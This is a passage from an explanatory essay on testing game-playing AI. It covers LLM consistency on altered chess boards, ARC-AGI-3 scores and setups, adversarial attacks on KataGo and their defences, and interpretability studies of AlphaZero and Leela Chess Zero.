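| Evaluator | Original position | Colours swapped | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, shallow search | −447 | +425 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −450 | −450 | 900 |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | −280 | −280 | 560 |
| DeepSeek Chat | −150 | +150 | 0 |

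Claude Sonnet 4.5's evaluation of the original position was within 3 centipawns of Stockfish's, so it would have scored almost full marks on an ordinary accuracy test. On the swapped board, its evaluation favoured the side without the queen. DeepSeek Chat's evaluations were perfectly consistent, but both underestimated the advantage compared with Stockfish's.

Hu and colleagues tested 500 pairs for each kind of change and counted a pair as consistent if the evaluations agreed to within 300 centipawns, about the value of a bishop or knight. DeepSeek Chat did best on swapped colours, with 77.4% of pairs consistent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst of the six, with 32.2%. The models usually did better when the researchers described the same position in words instead of in standard chess notation. GPT-5.1 was consistent on 97.4% of those pairs.

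Hu and colleagues rotated chess positions without pawns by 180 degrees, and no model was consistent on more than 10.6% of the pairs of original and rotated positions. The models often refused to evaluate the rotated position, usually on the grounds that it was illegal. In 818 answers, the stated reason was that one side had more than one king, although every position had exactly one king of each colour.

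An average over the pairs with ordinary scores would have hidden much of this. GPT-5.1 had the largest average inconsistency on rotated boards, about 2,500 centipawns, because it gave ordinary scores to both positions in 366 pairs. DeepSeek Chat's average was about 1,000, but it came from only 32 pairs. In 258 of its other pairs, at least one of the two answers was a forced mate that Stockfish hadn't found. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend reporting what happened to every pair, including refusals.

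The six models date from 2025, and five of them answered without reasoning first, so newer models may well do better.

### Unfamiliar games

A more radical test than changing a familiar game is to give the system a game it has never encountered. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 such games, of which 110 are private. The screen is a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells. The player has a few keys and can sometimes click on a cell, but receives no instructions, so it has to find out what the controls do, what counts as winning, and how to win. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

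The foundation scores efficiency as well as success. On each completed level, it divides the number of actions a fairly good human needed by the number the model used, and squares the result. A model gets 25% for the level if it takes twice as many actions as the human, and 1% if it takes ten times as many. Later levels count for more.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished all its levels. So "humans can solve 100% of the games" means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all.

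In March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In the foundation's example of a game with five levels, finishing only the first level at human speed is worth about 6.7%, so the models rarely got that far. Six months later, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one in November.

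The two setups differ in what the model retains between moves. The standard setup keeps only the notes the model saves. The adapted setup also keeps the model's reasoning and compresses long histories.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similarly large effect for an earlier OpenAI model, which scored 7.8% when the official setup discarded its reasoning after each action and 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, responded that it is fair to use general settings available to every user, but not setups built for the benchmark.

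Chollet's distinction seems right. Keeping a model's reasoning gives it no information about the games, but some custom setups contain human strategies and can greatly affect scores. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one public game without a custom setup and 97.1% with one built by outside researchers. It scored 0% both ways on another game. In the first game, some of the skill evidently came from the people who designed the setup, much as people supplied Deep Blue's chess knowledge.

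The way a game is presented can also affect how well a system plays it. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five public ARC-AGI-3 games as text, keeping the logic as close to the originals as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five without being told the rules, although it had scored only 0.4% on the private games in March. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the public games are easier and the text versions lose some of the spatial reasoning. They still suggest that some of the failure in March came from difficulty handling the grid rather than an inability to discover rules.

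GPT-6 Astra's result is good evidence that its competence carries over to new conditions. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize also reports that it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. A specialised optimiser such as KataGo cannot attempt these games.

There are still two reasons for caution. Developers could train a model on large numbers of similar games. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier tests. In one of them, Gemini 3 used the test's code for colours although nobody had given it the code. The foundation made the private games of ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones to make such training harder. According to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*, ARC Prize also cautions that a near-perfect score in these closed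 environments doesn't prove general intelligence.

### When the change is unfair

Anyone whose system fails one of these tests can object, sometimes correctly, that the change was unfair. The system may understand the game but be unable to read the new screen, or the change may be one that would have made a competent person fail too.

A change is unfair if a good player would probably fail after it too, and a drop in score is then weaker evidence of a shortcut. Suppose that 90% of systems relying on a shortcut would lose their score after some change, but only 10% of systems that understand the game would. By the odds formula from earlier, a drop then multiplies the odds that a system relies on a shortcut by nine. If half of the systems that understand the game would also lose their score, the same drop multiplies the odds by only 1.8.

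A human control group gives a rough estimate of that probability. People improved on most of the simplified Atari games, so those changes were probably fair. They did worse in Ms. Pac-Man with a new maze, so the agents' drop there is weaker evidence. People aren't a perfect control, because they bring knowledge from outside the game and, unlike the trained agents, could learn during their 15 minutes on the variation.

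Training a new agent on the changed game is another useful control. It was conclusive for Pong but not for Kangaroo, where the original agent may have scored zero because it lacked a skill, or merely because the change removed the only rewards it had learned to collect.

Testers can also check separately whether the system has read the input correctly. The complaints about extra kings show that the models often misread the notation of Hu and colleagues' rotated boards. Across the six models, refusals and missing evaluations for the same positions rose from 355 before rotation to 1,367 afterwards. The rotated boards also usually had White's king near the top, and a human master might need a second look. The rotation result therefore mainly shows trouble with reading unusual positions rather than poor chess judgement. The swapped colours are better evidence about judgement, because the models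 gave ordinary scores to most of those pairs.

Every skill has limits, and a tester who keeps changing the game will eventually find them, so the claim under test should be explicit. If the makers of the Pong agent claim that it has learned to follow the ball, the lazy opponent is a fair test, which the agent failed. The test is irrelevant if they claim only that the agent wins at ordinary Pong.

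Passing such a test is harder to interpret than failing it. The larger board exposed Program A's rule, but it could not have exposed a weakness unrelated to distances from the edge. Each change rules out only the shortcuts it would break, and people choose changes by guessing where a system might be weak. A computer can search for weaknesses more thoroughly. Fluri and colleagues used an algorithm to evolve chess positions that made Leela's outputs inconsistent, and it found up to nine times as many large inconsistencies as random sampling did.

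## Opponents trained to find weaknesses

Researchers can also look for a system's weaknesses by training a second program, called an adversary, that is rewarded only for beating that system. The adversary doesn't need to play well in general, so it can learn tricks that no sensible player would try.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained opponents to find weaknesses in KataGo. They chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It was far stronger than it needed to be to count as superhuman, and it had trained entirely by playing against itself, so its opponent was always trying to win. An idealised form of this self-play converges on a strategy that nobody can exploit.

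### Training against a frozen copy

The researchers took a trained KataGo network and kept its weights fixed. In the game, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. It had no access to the weights, but it could feed any position into KataGo's network and read the output, as anyone who downloads KataGo can.

The adversary's network started from random weights and learned by playing the frozen copy. It trained only on its own turns, because otherwise it would have learned to imitate KataGo. Its tree search used KataGo's policy network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas a normal search assumes that the opponent chooses moves the way the searching program does.

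A random network almost always loses to KataGo, so it has trouble learning how to win. Wang and colleagues therefore trained their adversary against an early, weaker version of KataGo first and switched to a stronger one whenever the adversary was winning often enough. Once the adversary could beat the strongest version, they gradually increased KataGo's search, measured in visits, or simulations per move.

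The first weakness they found was close to a technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the computer rules KataGo used, a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, even hopeless ones. The adversary claimed one corner and scattered stones elsewhere. KataGo, playing without search, passed too early and lost 99.9% of the games. Human players would normally agree to remove the hopeless stones before counting, in which case KataGo would have won.

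The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change. The adversary lost all 1,000 of its next games. They trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it found a much more serious weakness.

### The cyclic attack

Go players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group, and the empty points directly next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group. A group that surrounds two separate empty points, called eyes, is permanently safe, or "alive", because the opponent can't fill both at once.

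The attack goes roughly like this:

1. The adversary builds a small group in an area that KataGo controls.
2. KataGo surrounds the group, and its surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The adversary places stones around the outside of the ring, cutting it off from KataGo's other stones.
4. It fills the ring's liberties one at a time. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but plays elsewhere.
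5. The adversary fills the last liberty and captures the ring, which is usually big enough to decide the game.

KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often collapses only one move before its ring of stones is captured. By then it is far too late to save the ring, though a weak human player could have done so earlier.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
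|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout. The researchers estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The last row is based on only 50 games, so the true win rate could be from about 58% to 84%, but even at the low end the adversary wins more games than it loses.

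Search helps KataGo, but not enough to make it safe from the adversary. The adversary gains nothing from searching beyond about 600 visits, which suggests that it doesn't win by calculating further ahead than KataGo.

Finding the attack took a lot of computing, the equivalent of about 2,200 days on a single graphics processor, or 14% of what KataGo's own training had used. The result is still notable because the adversary isn't a better Go player than KataGo, as human amateurs beat it.

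Elo ratings can't describe this situation. A score of 97.3% against KataGo would put the adversary about 620 points above it, but KataGo is well above the professionals, who are well above the amateurs who beat the adversary. Some researchers had argued that such cycles become rarer as players get stronger, but this one includes one of the strongest players in the world.

### Other programs and human attackers

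The adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. These win rates are low, but the adversary had never trained against either program, and its search predicted their moves as if they were KataGo's. ELF had won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30, so a program that loses to amateurs would be expected to win far less than 3.5% of its games against ELF.

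Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when each had 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used the method against several more programs.

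These wins show that the adversary had found a method general enough for a person to learn and use against programs the adversary had never played, so the method was not just a sequence of moves that happened to confuse one set of weights.

### Why KataGo misjudges rings

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 explainer of the attack, includes a long comment from David Wu, KataGo's creator, on what might be going wrong. KataGo's network was convolutional, so in each layer information passed mostly between neighbouring points of the board. Such a network could count a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone.

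In a line of stones with five liberties, the totals from the two ends add up correctly. In a ring, the messages can travel all the way round, so the network may count the same five liberties as ten or fifteen and judge the ring safe when it is nearly dead. To avoid this, the network would have to track which points it had already counted, which is harder to learn and almost never matters.

Wu was more than 70% confident that this was broadly right. As evidence, he found that when he edited a position to break the ring while keeping the inner group surrounded, the misjudgement usually went away. So the misjudgement came from the ring itself, not from surrounded groups or long fights in general.

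Convolution does not fully explain the weakness. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes a Go program trained with a vision transformer, a network in which every point can exchange information with every other point in a single layer. The program reached roughly the level of top human players with 32,768 visits per move, and won two of three games against professionals. With twice as many visits, it still lost 78% of its games to a version of the cyclic adversary that the researchers had trained further against it.

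Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead, since a program that only meets copies of itself may never have to learn about rings. But *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same weakness in a convolutional network that had learned from a million human games. Rings are rare in human games as well, so the most likely cause in both cases is a shortage of examples.

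Architecture probably still matters somewhat. When Ju and colleagues mixed transformer layers into their network, the attack's estimated chance of success over 24 of the original adversary's games fell from 70% to 24%. But they did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, a test that other defences have failed.

### Why ordinary results missed the flaw

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts used it every day. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before they did. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt arise in fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary games. Self-play is even less likely to expose the problem, because a copy of KataGo that also rates the ring as safe is unlikely to attack it.

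A little arithmetic shows how much a clean record can hide. If a program's true loss rate is *p*, it gets through *n* independent games without a loss with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest loss rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 games without a loss, one can be 95% confident that the loss rate is below about 1%. ELF's 20 wins against professionals only show that its loss rate against them was below about 14%. (The approximation gives 15%, as it is slightly too cautious for so few games.)

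The calculation assumes that future opponents come from the same source as past ones. Let *q*(*o*) be the share of games against opponent *o*, and *L*(*o*) the program's loss rate against that opponent. Then there are two quantities one might care about:

average-case loss rate = sum over opponents of *q*(*o*) × *L*(*o*)

worst-case loss rate = the largest *L*(*o*) for any opponent

A program's results in ordinary games put a limit on its average loss rate but give almost no information about its loss rate against the opponent best able to exploit its weaknesses. Suppose a program loses every game in which a large ring appears and wins all the others, and that rings appear in one ordinary game in 1,000. Its average loss rate is 0.1%, but it would lose every game against an opponent that can always create a ring. It has a 74% chance of playing 300 ordinary games without meeting a ring. Over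 3,000 ordinary games it would lose about three times, and anyone looking at the results would probably attribute the losses to ordinary mistakes.

An adversary's win rate is a lower limit on how often the system can be made to lose, since a better adversary might exist. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of safety, because the attacker might have given up too soon.

### Defences that worked until the next attack

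In December 2022, Wu's team began using hand-made positions, with the cyclic attack already under way, to start 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. This worked well against the original adversary, which won none of its 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits per move.

Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new network, and the adversary started winning again. Tseng and colleagues did the same with later networks and tried two defences of their own. One was the vision transformer, and the other was nine rounds in which KataGo and an adversary took turns learning to beat each other.

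| Defended network | New attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
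| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, separately trained | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences gave some protection. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the 65% in the third row falls to 27% when KataGo has 65,536 visits. The win rate of the separately trained attack on the nine-round network drops from 81% to 4% when the visits rise from 512 to 4,096. Extra search had helped the undefended network much less.

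In the nine-round experiment, about 18% of KataGo's training games were against the latest adversary, a far higher share than Wu's team had used. KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of these games. The next adversary would then move the ring, change its size, or arrange the stones inside it differently, and often start winning again. A person who knew how to handle one version would hardly notice these differences.

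Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. This gives some hope for defence, because a way of finding attacks that needed less computing would allow training against many more of them. Tseng and colleagues also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or letting the defender keep learning while it is under attack.

### The gift attack

The December 2023 network had a second weakness that did not involve rings. In the gift attack, KataGo plays a move that loses two stones and gains nothing in return. KataGo could normally capture one stone back immediately, but here that would repeat an earlier whole-board position, which the superko rule forbids to prevent endless games. The adversary uses the extra turn to rescue a group that had looked dead.

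KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives an input marking the moves that the rule forbids. Wu's explanation, in a comment under *Beyond the Board* (a summary of the work on defences), is that the same arrangement of stones is fairly common in ordinary games, but the moves usually come in a different order, so the rule doesn't apply and the gift is harmless. When he changed the version of the superko rule in the network's input, its predictions for these positions did not change.

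This clearly fails the test Harding and Sharadin suggest, because the alteration mattered to the result and the output did not reflect it. The attack is still less worrying than the cyclic one, because the network misses something only two or three moves ahead, which a moderate amount of extra search usually finds. But 512 visits is already well above the roughly 64 at which Tseng and colleagues consider KataGo superhuman, and the adversary needed only 6% of the computing used to train KataGo.

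### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

Newer networks have trained for roughly another year or two on hand-made positions. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo*, an interview published in March 2026, Wu says KataGo now judges the vast majority of the old problem positions correctly, but he still calls the underlying problem unsolved. Rings can differ in size, number of liberties, the eyes inside them and the groups around them, and some combination will always be missing from the training data.

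The Go teacher Nate Morse gave a similar account to Lantz in *Go Lives* in August 2026. He says that the obvious version of the attack no longer works, and that Shin Jin-seo did not use it in his match against KataGo the month before. Morse is sure other weaknesses exist, but expects most to be harder for people to understand than the ring.

KataGo also gained a transformer-based network in the summer of 2026. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement from a company that sells Go analysis, says that the network misreads complicated fights less often. The improvement may well extend to some fights around rings. But the earlier vision transformer still had the weakness, which is a good reason not to assume that it has gone.

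Neither Wu nor Morse gives a win rate for an adversary trained against a 2025 or 2026 network, so their accounts are poor evidence about new attacks, though they are good evidence that the known ones have stopped working. The May 2024 network had also learned to handle the attacks its developers knew about, but it then lost 56% of its games to an attack that used a bigger ring.

### A missing concept or a gap?

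These results may mean that KataGo never understood a basic part of Go. Beginners learn about liberties in their first lesson, and much of the game consists of working out which groups will live. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* says its author had been certain that programs like KataGo had learned these ideas properly, but concludes that they had learned an approximation that worked in training.

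Wu's comments support a more charitable reading, that KataGo is competent but has a gap. He describes two ways of counting a group's liberties. One is to count the distinct empty points next to the whole group. The other is to go from stone to stone, adding up each one's liberties with a few corrections, but without remembering which stones have already been counted. The two methods agree on nearly every group that occurs in normal play. People can misjudge rings too. In the two-headed dragon, a looped group appears to have only useless eyes but is alive, and players who haven't seen the shape before often get it wrong.

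Both readings fit the original attack, but KataGo's response to correction is more informative. A person who has misunderstood rings can usually correct the mistake after an explanation and a few examples. KataGo trained on such positions for well over a year and still failed when the ring was longer or had different contents. If it had only been missing one fact about an otherwise sound concept, the training should have generalised further.

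KataGo plays well in an enormous range of positions it has never seen, which is why professionals study with it. But its method of judging groups does not carry over to groups that form rings, and learning about some rings helps it only a little with others. This weakness mostly doesn't matter when reviewing an ordinary game, but it is a fairly strong reason to think KataGo lacks the human concept of a liberty.

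### Would a person do any better?

Nobody has ever repeatedly attacked a frozen copy of a human champion. A commenter on the 2023 explainer imagines someone querying a simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times to find a pattern that makes it lose, then using that pattern against Carlsen himself. The commenter thinks it would be borderline whether that person had really beaten him. Morse likewise says that anyone who looks for a player's mistakes will find some, and that looking for them is "kind of rude".

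This is a good objection to the claim that people have no such weaknesses. They probably do, and no experiment is likely to show how bad they are. The objection is a weaker defence of KataGo. The explainer's reply is that exploiting Carlsen's flaws would presumably take another very strong grandmaster, whereas a program that loses to beginners can exploit KataGo's. The part about Carlsen is a guess, but the part about KataGo is established. Pelrine also didn't need to make millions of queries himself, and he beat some programs that the adversary had never trained against.

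Freezing a network's weights prevents it from learning from one game to the next, which people can do. A professional who lost a huge ring of stones in one game would be on guard in the next, but a KataGo network with fixed weights is as vulnerable to the adversary in its hundredth game as in its first. The test is still fair for comparing a person and a program as learners, because this difference is part of the comparison. It is also fair for judging only what the finished program can do, because its weights are fixed in normal use anyway.

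Tseng and colleagues propose that a program should not make game-losing blunders that a human would not make. Applying this standard doesn't require freezing any player. None of their defended programs met it, and a human expert reproduced several of the new attacks by hand.

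## Evidence from inside the network

David Wu guessed that KataGo has trouble with rings because of how its network counts liberties. He tested this from outside by editing positions and watching how the evaluations changed. When a network is open, researchers can also test such guesses directly by recording and overwriting any of the numbers it computes while choosing a move. Recording and overwriting are process-based methods, which judge a system by how it computes its outputs.

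A chess network turns the position into a long list of numbers, and each of its layers computes a new list from the previous one. These intermediate numbers are the network's activations. A policy head turns the last list into move probabilities, and a value head turns it into an evaluation. AlphaZero's chess network has 16,384 activations after each of its 20 main layers, and nobody can tell what they mean by looking at them.

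### Probes for human concepts

A probe is a small formula that tries to recover some fact about the position from one layer's activations. Suppose the fact is whether the opponent threatens checkmate. Researchers collect thousands of positions, work out the right answer for each, run the network on them, and fit a weighted sum:

probe's answer = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *b*

The *z*s are activations, and fitting sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. If the formula also works on new positions, the layer holds the information in an easily readable form. The formula has to be simple, because a complicated one could compute the answer itself.

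The pieces on the board already determine whether there is a threat, so the network can only make that information easier to extract. A useful test is therefore to compare a probe fitted to the network's activations with one fitted to the raw board.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, ran this comparison for well over a hundred concepts. They took some from the evaluation formula of Stockfish 8, such as king safety and mobility, and wrote 116 others themselves, such as forks and pins. They fitted probes at every layer and at many points during training, using up to 100,000 positions from human games per concept. For concepts with a numerical value, they scored each probe as follows:

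*r*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

Probes for Stockfish's overall evaluation scored above 0.75 after ten layers, once training had reached 64,000 of its million steps. Scores for many concepts began to improve at around 32,000 steps, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was also changing quickly. A second training run gave similar results. Probes for a checkmate threat became more accurate from layer to layer, which suggests that the network computes at least one of the opponent's possible replies without any tree search.

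In all 12 of the probe's extreme errors where it rated White's position higher than Stockfish's formula did, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore captures in progress because Stockfish's search plays them out, but AlphaZero's network apparently takes them into account.

AlphaZero never trained on human games, so this overlap with human concepts is more informative than Maia's human style. But the overlap is incomplete. Probes did badly on some concepts, many of them about pawns, and Stockfish's formulas only approximate what a grandmaster means by "king safety".

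### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

A probe can only find a concept that somebody has already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that people might not have. They began with plans, meaning sequences of moves from AlphaZero's search. For each plan, they looked for the simplest pattern of activations that went with it, one that used as few activations as possible.

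They then removed most of the candidates with two filters. A concept had to be teachable, meaning that another AI system without it did better at a task after learning it. It also had to be new, which they tested by checking whether it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.

Finally, they found positions that illustrated each remaining concept and gave them to four leading grandmasters. In one position, most players would capture a pawn with the rook and continue attacking on the king's side. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to the back rank, preparing to move its pieces to the other side of the board.

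After studying AlphaZero's moves in examples like this, all four grandmasters picked the same moves as AlphaZero more often than before. This is better evidence than the praise for move 37, because the players had to apply an idea to find a move rather than admire one that had already won. But the study had only four players, and a before-and-after comparison can't fully separate learning a concept from practice or from getting used to the kinds of moves AlphaZero plays. The result suggests that at least part of what AlphaZero learned is general enough for a person to use.

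### Patching and look-ahead in Leela

Probes show that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. Activation patching tests whether it does by changing the activations. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) applied this method to the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, without tree search, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The policy network is a 15-layer transformer with a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, which makes it convenient to study.

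In one of their puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and a rook gives checkmate on h4. Jenner and colleagues count each side's turn as a move, so the checkmate is the third move. Patching works like this:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and note the probability of the knight move.
2. Change a detail of the position, here on the square h6, so that the knight move becomes less attractive. Run the network again and save its activations.
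3. Run the original puzzle once more, but at one layer replace the activations of a single square, such as h4, with the saved ones.
4. See how far the probability of the knight move falls.

A large fall means the network was using something stored on that square at that layer. The researchers chose changes that strongly affected Leela but hardly affected a smaller, weaker version of it, to avoid details that a simple rule would detect.

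In the example, h6 mattered most in the early layers because it was the only square that had changed. In the middle layers, h4 mattered most, although the rook would not arrive there until the third move. In the last layers, g6 mattered most, where the knight lands. The same order appeared on average across about 22,500 puzzles.

The researchers measured the effects in log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the right move. At layer 10, patching the third move's square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential unrelated square lowered them by only 0.55.

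### Switching off parts of the network

Ablation means removing part of a network, usually by setting some numbers to zero, to see what stops working. Jenner and colleagues used it to find how information gets from h4 to g6. Transformers pass information between positions through components called attention heads. Each of Leela's heads has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, one for each pair of sending and receiving squares.

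One head in layer 12 often had a large weight from the third move's square to the first move's square. The researchers set that single weight to zero and left about 1.5 million others unchanged. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by over 1.5, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

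They also found heads whose weights follow the moves of a particular piece, including 29 for rooks. In the example, blocking information out of h4 in the rook heads should hide that a rook there gives checkmate. In 60% of the longer puzzles, this kind of ablation lowered the log odds by at least 1.5.

A probe could identify the third move with 92% accuracy. A similar probe on an untrained copy of the network reached 15%, so most of the accuracy depended on what the network had learned in training.

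These results are strong evidence that Leela's network uses future moves when choosing the present one. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the searchless chess network of Ruoss and colleagues may do so too, since it has a similar design and strength. But the study of Leela covered only puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network does not. Patching the square of the opponent's reply also had little effect, which is odd if the network looks ahead. The reply may have been obvious in most of the puzzles.

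### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to the fifth and seventh moves. The count includes both sides' moves, so seven moves are four by the player and three by the opponent. Probes were less accurate for more distant moves. For the seventh move, their accuracy was low but still above that of probes on an untrained network.

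Cruz also tested whether the network compares different lines, using 609 puzzles in which it gave two good first moves a probability of about one half each. When he patched the square of the third move in one line, the network often shifted towards the first move of the other. A player comparing two plans would react the same way after finding a problem with one.

Cruz says he can't tell whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. The two may not be very different here. A network that has learned the general pattern "sacrifice, recapture, checkmate" and can apply it anywhere on the board has some grasp of tactics, but it may fail when a combination doesn't follow that pattern.

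There is similar evidence to Leela's from Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse onto marked squares. The boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2026) cites two studies that found learned planning inside networks that play this game, one by Bush and colleagues (2025) and one by Taufeeque and colleagues (2026). In both cases the planning mechanism affected what the network did. Bush and colleagues' agent had learned by model-free reinforcement learning, a method with no built-in planner.

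### Reading a move from each layer

Sandmann and colleagues investigated whether a network that has learned to look ahead always acts on the result. They used the logit lens, which reads a choice of move from an intermediate layer. To read layer 8, for example, they ran the network normally up to that layer, set the contributions of all later layers to zero, and passed what was left to the policy head. This gives the move the network would play if it stopped at layer 8.

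They held a tournament between these shortened versions of Leela's network. The layers are numbered from 0 to 14.

| Last layer used | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None (input only) | 351 |
| 5 | 993 |
| 10 | 1082 |
| 12 | 1356 |
| 13 | 1670 |
| 14 (full network) | 2268 |

Readouts from one puzzle show how the network's choice changes across its layers. Black can force mate by sacrificing a knight on g3. The early layers mostly favour captures. Layers 9 and 10 favour a queen check that loses the queen for nothing, and layer 12 favours a quiet rook move. The full network gives the knight sacrifice a probability of 87.5%.

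### Forgotten puzzles

In other puzzles the network goes the wrong way. In one, Black has a forced mate in two that starts with a queen capture on f1. Every other move loses.

| Layer | Queen takes on f1 | Queen to c8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.7% | 0.02% |
| 11 | 60.3% | 0.06% |
| 12 | 88.3% | 0.07% |
| 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| 14 (final output) | 5.8% | 37.0% |

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten when the right move is the top choice at some intermediate layer but not in the output. Among roughly 900,000 puzzles, they found 8,648 forgotten ones, counting only those that were hard for a weaker network and that the full network completed correctly once given the first move. The full network solved 23,601 puzzles that met the same standard of difficulty.

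In a more ordinary sample of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 88.6%. The paper's other percentages imply that it forgot roughly 450 of them. The researchers also found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks.

One objection is that the middle layers picked the right moves by luck, because they favour captures and checks, and in the forgotten puzzles 78% of the right moves are captures and 77% are checks. Layer 0 already gave the capture on f1 a probability of nearly 46%, almost certainly without computing the mate.

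Sandmann and colleagues answered this by repeating the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles, and found similar but somewhat smaller effects. Patching the third move's square still did unusual damage, and a probe could identify that square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In the example above, zeroing the single attention weight between the third and first moves' squares cut the probability of the right move from 5.8% to 1.0%.

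They then looked at 2,068 puzzles in which patching had revealed look-ahead and layer 13 still ranked the right move first. Zeroing that one weight displaced the move from first place in 29.9% of them, while zeroing all the head's other weights did so in 9.8%. Zeroing the corresponding weight in a second head as well raised the first figure to 44.4%. These figures are lower bounds, because the information can also travel by other routes. So look-ahead produced the right answer in a large minority of these puzzles. It probably helped in the rest, but a tendency to favour captures and checks could explain some of them.

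### Why the network drops the winning move

In 87% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, but the network usually plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its last layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most positions but wrong in these.

To test this, they measured how the moves favoured at each layer would change features such as king safety. They multiplied each move's probability by the change it would cause and added up the results. For example, if a layer gives 70% to a move that improves king safety by 10 centipawns and 30% to one that worsens it by 20, its preference for king safety is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 centipawn. Early and middle layers favoured threatening the opponent. Later layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

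This was only a correlation, so the researchers also intervened. In a method known as steering, they added a fixed list of numbers to the activations:

new activations = old activations + α × direction

Using positions from general play, the researchers chose the direction that most increased the influence of the opponent's threats on the network. A negative α reduced that influence. Steering in this direction at layer 13 with α = −0.5 recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, or about 6,200. Steering in random directions helped much less.

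In the sample of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129. It recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but it also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. So steering uncovered solutions that the network had already reached, but it also made the network more aggressive in general, which tends to help with puzzles because their solutions are so often sacrifices. The 71.7% is therefore weaker evidence of hidden solutions than it first appears, although it is good evidence that caution was part of the problem.

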